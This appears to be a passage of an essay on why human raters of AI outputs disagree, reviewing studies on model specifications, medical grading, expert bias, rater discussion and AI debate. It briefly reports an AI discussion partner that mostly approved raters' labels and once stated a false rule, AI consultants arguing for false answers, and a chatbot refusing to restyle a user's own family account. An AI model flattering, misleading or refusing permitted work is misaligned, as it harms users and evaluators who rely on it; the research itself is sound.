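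A developer can legitimately use guidelines to make raters agree when it needs consistent behaviour and presents the result as its policy. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a social media company that must moderate posts under its own rules. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the company's chosen view. Stipulating a definition is even easier to justify when a word is merely vague and several precise definitions would be acceptable. But agreement produced by stipulation gives no evidence about what people value or whether a question has a right answer. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them.

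### Ambiguity in rules for AI models

Developers also write rules for the models themselves, in documents often called model specifications or constitutions. These guide training and help people or other models judge the results. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for situations that such rules fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set each pair in conflict. They added versions in which the user leaned towards one of the two values.

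Twelve models answered over 300,000 of these requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 requests. Companies may want different behaviour from their models, so divergence between those models doesn't necessarily mean a rule is unclear. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published specification. A majority of three AI evaluators found fault with all five answers on 9.7% of the requests where the models diverged most, and on 0.7% of those where they diverged least.

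The evaluators also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of evaluators agreed on compliance between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Random guessing, with each evaluator faulting the same share of answers, would have produced 51% to 54% agreement. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, since Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48.1% of answers and OpenAI's o3 only 35.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro faulted 36.5%, almost the same share as o3, and the two still disagreed on 23% of answers. Newer evaluators might do better.

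Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than to raters overlooking something. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one that contained no false statements. o3 rated the response compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the requirement to be factual because it left out well-established theories. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating whether deliberate omissions count as inaccuracy.

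Other cases involve conflicting rules, not just an unclear word. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions. Clearer definitions might not resolve the conflict, and OpenAI would then have to decide which principle takes priority. In another case, a user asked for her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini approved of the refusal on the grounds that the specification allows polite pushback in the user's interest, while Claude objected on the grounds that it lets users transform their own material. A rule giving one of these clauses priority would probably make the evaluators agree, but people could still dispute whether the chatbot should rewrite the account.

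## More time, more context and more expertise

Once raters understand a question in the same way, a developer can check whether they had what they needed to answer it. The developer can give them more context or more time, or replace them with experts. Each of these changes addresses a different obstacle to judging the answer, so disagreement that remains after one change may still be due to another obstacle.

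### More context

People disagree even about what follows from a plain sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether such disagreement is just noise. Raters read one sentence, assumed it was true, and moved a slider to show how likely a second sentence was to be true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five existing datasets and had 50 people rate each pair. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

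If the disagreement were noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair with one curve and with a model that could use several, then checked how well each predicted 10 ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. But in 20% of pairs a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the one that could use several curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. In one such pair, the disagreement was over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force.

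A developer could not average these clusters away by collecting more ratings. However, the held-back ratings came from different people, so they don't show that any one rater would give the same answer again. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also deliberately kept the instructions light to get natural readings. Some raters may have asked what strictly follows from the first sentence and others what it normally suggests, in which case their disagreement would be due to underspecification.

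Perhaps the raters were filling in missing details differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and made a second version of each by swapping one word for a related one. Raters saw either the two words alone, both sentences, or the second sentence with the full paragraph containing the first.

| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Gain from allowing several clusters |
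|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The last column shows how much better the model with several clusters predicted held-back ratings. Both measures rose with more context, although the difference between 0.21 and 0.22 was not significant. When raters saw only "boating" and "picnicking", most agreed that one might or might not involve the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled out picnicking and a smaller group still thought it possible. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people use the same default meanings when they have little context, but guess at what the writer meant when they have a fuller text.

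They call the experiment exploratory. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which would raise the variance, but fatigue should scatter the ratings rather than sort them into groups. The comparison also changes the question from whether one word implies another to whether one sentence implies another.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, physicians disagreed more when information was missing, but nobody supplied the missing facts and asked them again, so we don't know how many of these disagreements would have been resolved. In the care-home case, more information could reduce disagreement or increase it. A doctor's note about the mother's recent infection might bring raters closer to agreement, while an account of what she once told her sister about nursing homes could give them something new to disagree about.

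### Separating doubt from disagreement

Since context can widen a split, a developer would do better to add it only to items where raters need it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to find those items by asking each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. The average width of the ranges measures how unsure individual raters are, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. They measure disagreement by comparing the ranges' actual overlap to the overlap expected if the ranges were placed at random on the scale.

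Suppose two raters score how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1. If both accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the ambiguity is 0.6, the width of each range. The disagreement score is the overlap expected by chance minus the actual overlap. Here the ranges overlap completely and the overlap expected by chance is 60%, so the score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If one rater instead accepts 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.7 to 0.9, the ambiguity is only 0.2. But the ranges don't overlap at all, and the overlap expected by chance is 20%, so the disagreement score is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. The midpoints average 0.5 in both cases, so a team that kept only the average would miss the difference.

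Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks: rating 50 pairs of words for similarity and rating 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. For each task, one group of 25 workers had no help and another saw context, either a sample sentence for each word or the post that each comment replied to. A third group got extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their own disagreements in a live chat.

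| Change compared with no help | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement in the most disputed tenth of items, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement across all items, with context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The increases in the last row were not significant at Chen and Zhang's threshold. The reductions were significant, but they were measured on only five items, a tenth of the 50, and only about five workers rated each item in each condition. Chen and Zhang chose these items because their first scores were extreme, and extreme scores tend to fall when new people rate the same items, even without help.

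This effect should also have lowered the scores under the other aid, so those scores are a partial check on it. Guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones. But the two aids did not differ significantly from each other either, so some of the reductions may be due to chance.

The guidelines reduced disagreement partly because they specified the answer. One guideline states that antonyms such as "light" and "dark" are similar, so the reduction doesn't show that the original raters lacked ability. The guidelines also made workers less sure of their scores for the most disputed word pairs, perhaps by drawing attention to meanings they had not considered.

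Context could raise doubt in a similar way. "Bank" and "money" became more ambiguous when the sample sentence described a man sitting on the bank of a river. *Judgment Sieve* treats this as desirable, because the raters had been sure only while they had the wrong meaning in mind. In a simulation, Chen and Zhang gave context only to the most ambiguous tenth of items and guidelines only to the most disputed tenth. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell, but not significantly.

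Adding ranges to a rating task takes little effort and helps separate raters' uncertainty from their disagreement, which a single score mixes up. But ranges only capture doubt that raters are aware of. A rater who has never heard of delirium may give a narrow, confident range, and so may the specialist who disagrees with her. The workflow would classify their split as disagreement and send it for discussion, when the first rater needed a medical fact. A wide range is also hard to interpret, because the rater may not know the right score, or may understand the item perfectly and think several scores would be fair.

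### More time

A rater who hurried can do better with more time. Control items, whose answers are known, are the easiest way to see whether time is enough for a rater who lacks knowledge. GPQA, a test by Rein and colleagues, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% of the questions right, after spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would have yielded 25%.

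These people would also have disagreed widely. If their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three options, two of them would choose the same option on only 0.34² + 3 × 0.22² = 26% of questions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Some wrong answers were probably more popular than others, which would raise the figure. Still, an observer who saw only the votes and knew how long everyone had worked might conclude that the questions had no right answers.

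*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test for AI search tools, is a second example, in which people lack an obscure fact instead of scientific training. Each of its 335 questions has one short answer that reviewers checked against the sources. Three people then tried to answer each question by searching the web, and the designers kept only the questions that none of them solved within 30 minutes. To qualify as question writers, candidates had to attempt 10 similar questions, spend at least two hours before giving up, and answer at least two correctly.

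Both tests use questions meant to resist this kind of effort, so the results do not show how often extra time fails on ordinary rating tasks. GPQA's results also don't show how much time helps, because no group had to answer quickly. But they show that a split can persist after ample time and research even when the questions have right answers. When raters lack this kind of knowledge, a split that remains after extra time is weak evidence that a question has no right answer, as is a split that remains after raters receive a leaflet that few of them read.

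### More expertise

On the GPQA questions, people who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for problems they identified afterwards. Again assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly, two experts with the lower score would agree on 46% of questions, compared with 26% for the outsiders, because more experts know the answer. But experts still missed at least a quarter of the questions, so disagreement between them does not show that a question has no right answer.

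Expert ratings of AI outputs are harder to interpret because there is usually no answer key. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a written criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ on about 35% of cases, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.36. OpenAI attributed the disagreements to ambiguous criteria and conversations, and to differences in physicians' specialisms, risk tolerance and preferred communication style. These explanations include underspecification, gaps in knowledge and differences in values.

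*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* makes some simple explanations for the physicians' disagreement less likely. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialism did not disagree measurably less, but their specialisms were guessed from the cases they had graded, which could have hidden a real effect.

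The physicians were judging the chatbot's answer rather than the medical question, which may explain why they split no more often when the medicine itself was ambiguous. Experts can agree that a medical question is open, and that a good answer should tell the patient so. Similarly, all 20 care-home raters might approve of an answer that sets out the case for each choice, even if they disagree about what the daughter should do. Agreement about such an answer would not show that the underlying question has a right answer.

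No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Studies of breast biopsies suggest it could be a lot. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites one in which pathologists reached only 48% agreement on atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells. In another, pathologists who saw the same atypia sample again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If pathologists agree with each other almost as often as with themselves, lasting differences between them probably explain little of the disagreement. A developer who recruits experts should therefore have them grade some items twice, as it would with any other raters.

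How well experts agree also depends on the answers they judge. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of physicians graded answers from 11 AI models, with 82,500 matched decisions per group. The researchers scored how closely the groups' decisions matched on each case, with 1 as a perfect match. Between 5.3% and 6.5% of cases scored below 0.6 for the three models with the most agreement, compared with more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The physicians had the same training for every model, so the difference must come partly from the answers. A developer can't assume that a panel that agrees on one model's outputs will agree as well on the next model's.

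### Experts on moral questions

Physicians can help with the medical part of the care-home question. A developer might turn to moral philosophers for the conflict between the mother's safety and her wishes. There is no answer key for their verdicts, but researchers can check whether the verdicts depend on things that should not matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

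Participants chose between two programmes for a disaster that threatened, for example, 800 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the outcomes were the same. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when they read about people saved, and 79% when they read about deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%, so the wording affected philosophers at least as much.

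If one of the programmes is right under both wordings, many philosophers chose wrongly. If the gamble is right and equal numbers saw each wording, 68% of one group and 21% of the other chose wrongly, or about 44% overall. If the safe programme is right, about 56% chose wrongly. But each programme saves 200 people on average, so perhaps neither is better. In that case, neither choice was a mistake, and the wording influenced a decision that the reasons didn't settle. The result is consistent with both an inability to judge and the absence of a right answer.

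Another possible explanation is that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "will die" in the same way, so that the two wordings describe different outcomes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario each person read, in which the wording was reversed. Instead, people's second answers moved towards those typical of the first wording.

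The order of scenarios also mattered in the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone causes the death of one. In one version a person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one, and in another a person pushes a hiker into its path. Participants gave both acts the same moral rating 24% of the time when they read about the diversion first, and 45% when they read about it second. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were affected no less than others. Asking a rater twice is therefore a better way to check whether her view is settled than relying on her own report.

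Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested reflection by telling half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and making them wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley scenario was 98 seconds, against 49 for the other participants. They gave the two acts the same rating less often (39% against 54%), so reflection seems to have changed some verdicts, but it did not measurably reduce the effects of order or wording. This is evidence that a brief pause does not remedy those effects. Longer study might help more, since a minute and a half is far less time than a moral philosopher would spend on a problem at work.

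Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might work better. But to give feedback on a question such as how to weigh safety against a person's wishes, the trainer would first have to know the right answer.

### Matching the aid to the gap

A developer should choose an aid by asking what the raters might lack.

| Aid | What it can test for | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Haste and inattention | Missing knowledge, which a rater may not be able to find or recognise |
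| More context | Missing facts about this case | Not knowing what those facts mean |
| More expertise | Missing general knowledge or skill | Gaps that experts share, and sensitivity to order and wording |

In version one of the care-home example, extra time might help a rater who skimmed past the fact that the mother's confusion grew worse within days, but only if the rater knows why that matters. A note that the mother had just started a new medicine would help only raters who know that medicines can cause sudden confusion. A specialist in elderly care needs neither the extra time nor the note. A developer who gave raters only more time and context could find them still divided and wrongly conclude that they disagreed about values.

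If the developer gives everyone all three aids at once and the disagreement disappears, it won't know whether the raters had lacked time, context or expertise. It could instead assign raters at random to get more time, more context or no help, and have a separate panel of specialists judge the same answers. Each group would need its own control items. For the group with more time, these could be answers with an error that careful rereading would reveal.

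None of these aids directly tests a rater's skill at weighing safety against the mother's wishes. But the developer can check whether the raters' verdicts depend on presentation, by reversing the order of the two answers for half the raters and by describing the same risk to some as a 20% chance of a serious fall and to others as an 80% chance of no serious fall. If the share who prefer B changes with the order or the wording, the 12–8 split partly reflects how the developer presented the question. If it doesn't, the developer has ruled out one specific failing in the raters' judgment.

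## Explanation and discussion between raters

Raters can also tell each other facts that some of them lack. If one of the 20 care-home raters recognises the signs of delirium, she can tell the others, and the developer doesn't have to guess which fact they are missing. But people who discuss a question may also agree because they want to finish, or because they don't want to be the only one who objects.

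### Arguing about questions with a known answer

If a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often an argument moves someone toward it. Two studies did this with hard sentences from the same task, in which a rater decides whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. Official guidelines determine the answer, sometimes in surprising ways. Holding national office in a country counts as having lived there, but working in a city does not.

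Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, had raters exchange written arguments without meeting. Each rater answered, explained her answer, read an argument for the opposite answer, and could then change her answer. Raters who only answered were right 59% of the time. Raters who also had to explain their answers were right 66% of the time before they read anyone else's argument, and 71% afterwards. More than half of the gain therefore came before that reading, though Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the two groups attracted different kinds of workers. A developer who wants to know what discussion adds needs a comparison group that writes explanations but doesn't read any.

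Raters sometimes found bad arguments persuasive. In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many raters to abandon a right answer as good arguments persuaded to adopt one. In a later experiment, Drapeau and colleagues added better-written counterarguments of their own. Raters changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these and 20% of the time after reading other raters' arguments, but about the same proportion of changes led to the right answer in both cases.

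Argument still produced more accurate answers than voting. On these sentences, a majority vote was right 58% of the time, and adding voters hardly helped because most raters made the same mistakes. The full MicroTalk procedure, which kept only raters who wrote relatively complex explanations, reached 84%.

In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019), raters who disagreed discussed their answers in pairs by live chat, after training to recognise good arguments and cite the guidelines by name. Their accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for raters who read a single prepared counterargument. In a chat, each person can respond to the specific mistake the other has made. Chats took nearly four minutes, while written counterarguments took about 14 seconds. On a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, the accuracy of 12 raters rose from 66.7% to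 98.8%.

Cicero matched each rater with several partners in turn. A rater persuaded of a minority answer could then argue for it with raters she used to agree with, which gives a lone expert a chance to persuade a confused majority. A false answer can spread in the same way. Matching ends only when every pair of raters who still disagree has talked, so on a question with no right answer, the last dissenters would have to defend their answers to one partner after another.

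### Groups that are allowed to fail

Both studies used questions that had a right answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked when discussion settles a disagreement. They recruited 316 people through Amazon's crowdwork site for two tasks. One was the same kind of task about people and places, with official answers for 25 of its 40 sentences. The other was to judge whether each of 40 short Amazon product reviews was sarcastic. Five earlier raters had split three to two on each review.

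The study ran in four stages, an hour apart:

1. Each rater labelled 10 texts alone, highlighted the evidence, and said whether she expected others to disagree and why.
2. The system put raters into groups of three with exactly one dissenter. Each had to post at least one comment in the group's chat, under a pseudonym.
3. Each posted at least one more comment, then chose a final label on her own. She could also answer "irresolvable".
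4. The group saw everyone's final answers.

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group ended up choosing the same one of the two original labels. Because some people dropped out, the researchers analysed 308 of the 418 groups. Of these, 206 were split two against one and 102 one against one.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a group changes the odds of a resolution while the other features stay fixed. The last column of the table gives their coefficients converted into odds.

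| Difference between groups | Coefficient | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| All members, rather than none, called the case subjective | −2.16 | 0.12 |
| All members, rather than none, blamed a fuzzy definition | −1.45 | 0.23 |
| All members, rather than none, blamed contradictory evidence | −1.48 | 0.23 |
| All members wrote equally much, rather than one writing almost nothing | −1.49 | 0.23 |
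| Two against one, rather than one against one | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sarcasm task, rather than people and places | +0.61 | 1.84 (not significant) |

If a three-member group would have a 50% chance of agreeing when nobody calls the case subjective, that chance falls to about 33% when one member does and to about 10% when all three do.

The regression used the reasons that raters gave after the discussion, so it is weak evidence that raters can tell which questions have no right answer. They already knew how the discussion had gone, and they may have called a question subjective because they had failed to agree. A fairer test would use the reasons they gave in the first stage, before any discussion.

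The result for equal contributions surprised Schaekermann and colleagues, since people usually think balanced discussion is good. Perhaps one talkative member wore the others down, or perhaps the causation runs the other way, and two people who can't convince each other both keep typing. The result for group size may be simpler to explain, because three people have to agree rather than two.

### What a resolution is evidence of

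If discussion settled only questions with right answers, we would expect groups to resolve the sarcasm cases less often. The regression estimate instead suggests that these cases are easier to resolve, though it is compatible with anything from slightly harder to much easier.

However, this comparison controls for the raters' stated reasons, which differed between the tasks. After discussion, 43% of raters on the sarcasm task blamed a fuzzy definition, compared with 28% on the other task. If sarcasm is hard to agree about because nobody has defined it, adjusting for fuzzy definitions removes part of the effect the regression is meant to measure. The coefficient therefore does not show that groups resolved sarcasm cases as often overall as cases in the other task.

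Sarcasm is also a poor example of a question without an answer, because the person who wrote the review usually knows whether she was joking. One rater reported realising on rereading that the whole review was a joke, which sounds as if she had noticed a fact she missed the first time. Neither task asked raters to weigh one value against another, so we can't tell from the study how often discussion would settle a dispute like the one over whether the mother's safety or her wishes should come first.

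Raters could also agree on a wrong answer. In a second regression, on resolved cases with an official answer, Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were much less likely to have agreed on the right label if their members said the case needed more expertise than they had. The estimate is imprecise, but its direction makes sense, because three people who don't know the guidelines can still agree. Groups were more likely to be right if their members traced the disagreement to missing context. In this task, such disagreements could often be settled clearly, because the guidelines told raters not to fill in missing information themselves.

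On average, discussion improved accuracy on the people-and-places task. Schaekermann and colleagues compared raters' labels after discussion with their original labels and with those of two small control groups. One group of 24 people simply reconsidered their labels, and another of 26 reconsidered after learning how the others had voted, but without talking. Only the raters who had talked did measurably better than the original labels. This is some evidence that the reasons raters gave each other mattered, and not just a second look or the knowledge that others disagreed. However, the comparison left out any label that a rater had changed to "irresolvable", so a rater who gave up on a hard case could improve her score.

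The bonus offered to raters may also have affected their votes. Schaekermann and colleagues offered each rater an extra $0.50 for every case in which the whole group voted for the correct expert answer, and said that this answer might be "irresolvable". A rater with 10 disputed cases could earn $5 this way, while the rest of the study paid $6. Because the bonus required everyone to vote the same way, a lone dissenter who was sure she was right could earn it only by persuading the others or joining them. Few cases turned out to have an expert answer, so the researchers paid every group that had agreed on either label, but they decided this too late to affect anyone's vote.

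Chen and colleagues avoided this problem. They paid raters for taking part in each discussion, and on the word puzzle they added $0.25 if a rater finished with the right answer, whatever her partner thought. When a question may have no right answer, a developer can't pay raters for finding it, but it can pay them the same amount whether or not they agree.

### An AI system as the discussion partner

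Bringing raters together at the same time is expensive. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the other raters with Claude 3 Haiku, a now-old language model. They instructed it to ask Socratic questions about the rater's evidence and reasoning without adding outside knowledge. Each of 133 people labelled one sarcasm review and one sentence about people and places from Schaekermann and colleagues' study, exchanged at least two messages with the model about each, and then labelled both again.

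On the sentences with official answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. In the data from Schaekermann and colleagues' human discussions, it rose from 47.2% to 48.9%. The sarcasm reviews had no answer key, so accuracy couldn't be measured, but people changed their labels about as rarely after talking to the model as after talking to each other.

The gap between 64.8% and 48.9% overstates the advantage of the AI partner. The human figures include labels that nobody had discussed, because Schaekermann and colleagues sent only disputed cases to the groups. The labels were also spread differently across the sentences, so the right label was "not expressed" for 63% of the labels in the AI study and 74% in the human study. People in both studies wrongly chose "expressed" far more often than they wrongly chose "not expressed", so the mix in the human study was harder.

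The gain within the AI study is more informative, but it is small. Of 71 labels, 38 were right before the dialogue and 46 after it. Answering "not expressed" every time would have got 45 right. The model's messages also sometimes included the false claim that the text had to state the relation outright, which would push people towards "not expressed" whether or not that label was correct.

A general push toward "not expressed" doesn't explain the whole result. Overall, there were 10 more "not expressed" labels after the dialogue, and the totals changed as if nine of these were corrections and one was a new mistake. If people had switched 10 of their "expressed" labels at random, we would expect about six corrections and four mistakes, so they seem to have chosen fairly well which labels to change. However, the study had no group that explained its answers without a partner, and in *MicroTalk*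 explaining without one added seven points.

Confidence rose more than accuracy did. Across both tasks, people felt very sure of 58% of their labels before the dialogue with the model and 85% afterwards, but more than a third of the labels that could be checked were still wrong. The model's most common type of message approved the rater's label, and one participant compared the conversation to an echo chamber. Higher confidence after such a dialogue is not evidence that a rater has overcome a gap in her knowledge, so a developer should not give her vote more weight because of it.

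### Asking raters to judge the disagreement

Raters can also read each other's explanations without trying to agree. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024), raters label whether one sentence follows from another, explain their labels, and later assess the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if the rater who gave it no longer defends it, but if she still does, the disagreement may be a legitimate difference.

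This rule is good at finding slips. A rater who overlooked the words "over the past few days" in the daughter's message will probably withdraw her label when she sees them. The rule will miss a lasting gap in knowledge, just as repeating the question does, because a rater who believes that dementia always progresses this way will stand by her explanation. Her explanation is still useful to the developer, because a specialist can identify the false belief at once from reading it, but not from a vote for B.

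Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, let raters sort their disagreements into more categories. Their dataset records what potentially toxic Reddit comments imply, and about whom. For 47 English comments, the three expert annotators looked again at their own answers alongside everyone else's, corrected any mistakes, and classified the differences that remained. They then settled the final categories partly by majority vote and partly by discussion. The main categories were:

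- *Error*: at least one annotator had made a mistake.
- *Orthogonal*: the answers differed, but all were correct.
- *Subjective*: the annotators read the comment differently, but accepted that the other readings were valid.
- *Disjunct*: none of these applied, usually because one annotator rejected another's reading.

Annotators can give different answers that are still compatible. For a comment about an earthquake in Turkey, one annotator recorded that Muslim Turks had been harmed, and another that President Erdoğan had behaved badly. The comment implied both, and each annotator had picked a different implication as the main one. Under an agreement score, these answers would count as a conflict.

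All three annotators initially gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. When Schouten and colleagues also counted corrected errors and compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They conclude that much of the apparent disagreement was not real. That seems right for the separate questions, but less so for the implication as a whole. The annotators initially agreed on everything for only 4% of comments, and counting corrections and compatible answers raised this to 43%. Most of the remaining comments involved subjective differences.

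The 47 comments were also a favourable sample, because Schouten and colleagues chose only comments on which all three annotators already agreed about several basic questions, including whether the comment was potentially toxic. This left out the disputes most likely to involve values. "Subjective" here mostly refers to different readings of a text, which is closer to underspecification than to value indeterminacy.

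The same sorting might help with the care-home answers. If one rater explains that A is kinder and another that B is safer, both can be right. But if the second rater replies that A is not kind, because a fall would terrify the mother, they disagree about something the developer may be able to look into.

### Telling persuasion from conformity

The obvious objection to all of these methods is that people go along with each other. Annotators who see their colleagues' choices when they revise their answers may correct a mistake, or may just decide that their own answer isn't worth defending.

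Private answers are a partial remedy, because a rater who stopped arguing out of politeness can still vote for what she believes if nobody will see her vote. Schaekermann and colleagues had each rater choose her final label without seeing the others' choices, mainly to discourage strategic voting. The pseudonyms and the "irresolvable" option also made it easier to keep disagreeing. But the group saw every final answer in the last stage, so the votes were simultaneous but not secret, and the bonus still rewarded unanimity.

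Raters rarely used the "irresolvable" option. Khadar and colleagues found that people in the earlier study switched to it for about 3% of all labels in each task, where the total includes labels that nobody discussed. If raters used it to mark questions without a right answer, we might expect it to be rarer in the task with official guidelines. Some may have chosen it only because their group was stuck.

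Schaekermann and colleagues also tested directly for conformity. When a group split two against one, it settled on the majority's original answer about half the time, which they took as evidence that their design discouraged groupthink. The result can't support that conclusion, because the other half includes both groups that adopted the dissenter's answer and groups that never agreed. The figure could be the same even if groups almost never adopted the dissenter's answer.

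Control items offer a better test. Suppose a developer forms 100 groups in which the lone dissenter has the right answer and 100 in which the dissenter has the wrong one. If 60 dissenters in each set give in, being right made no difference, and conformity is the likely explanation. If 20 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones give in, the reasons raters gave probably had much to do with who changed their answer. The developer would learn how far to trust agreement among these raters before asking them questions that have no answer key.

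It can also compare separate groups that discuss the same question. Imagine a large population in which 60% prefer B, and suppose that every group of three simply adopts its majority's answer. Every group then agrees, and a developer who looked only within groups would see a complete resolution. But a random group has a majority for B with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so about 65% of groups settle on B and 35% on A. Two raters from different groups now agree 0.648² + 0.352² = 54% of the time, when they would have agreed 52% of the time with no discussion at all. If the groups had found a fact that settles the matter, such as the signs of delirium, raters from different groups should also have moved towards the same answer.

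Schaekermann and colleagues' design would allow this comparison, since up to 16 separate groups discussed each of the most ambiguous cases. They analyzed whether the members of each group agreed, but not whether different groups reached the same answer. Even if the groups did converge, the shared answer would need checking, because someone in every group might think of the same catchy but false argument. In *Judgment Sieve*, one set of workers turned their discussions into guidelines for others, which shows how easily an answer can spread from a discussion to people who took no part in it.

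As with a briefing, giving a rater a new case that depends on the same point can help show whether she learned something or only deferred to her group. The developer can also ask her about the original case again, alone, a week or two later. If she only deferred, she may well return to her old answer.

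## Help from AI critics and debaters

Discussion can only spread what at least one rater knows. If none of the 20 care-home raters has heard of delirium, they could talk for hours without anyone mentioning it. An AI system that knows more than they do could tell them about it, but it could also mislead them without their noticing.

*Debate* is one proposed way around this problem. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and criticize each other's arguments before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the debater with the right answer should usually win, even when the judge could not have found that answer alone.

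Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is right about half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary rating, where a rater reads an answer and nobody argues against it.

### Questions with known answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both methods on 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, received help and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5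 each took three turns of up to 100 words.

| Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges later put in a discussion group | 52.0% | 63.0% (62.2% after discussion) |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, groups voting with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains in the second and last rows of the table were statistically significant. The judges in the second row started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain could be a recovery from an unlucky start. The judges in the third row started at 52% and gained 11 points from reading a debate, which makes that explanation less likely. Still, 57.6% is not far above guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, so the true rate could plausibly be between 47% and 67%.

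A developer who saw only the votes would have missed this improvement. If all the questions were equally hard, the judges' votes would have split 41–59 before the debate and 58–42 afterwards, so two judges would have agreed about equally often (51.5% of the time before and 51.2% afterwards).

The fourth row is like giving a rater a new case to see whether she learned something. For example, some judges read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answered a question about a crash in 2000. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the judges' 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

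The 65.3% in the last row comes from a reanalysis that combined judges' votes into group decisions. Weighting votes by confidence can help because more confident judges were right more often. Those who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the judges. After a dialogue with a Socratic chatbot, by contrast, people's confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

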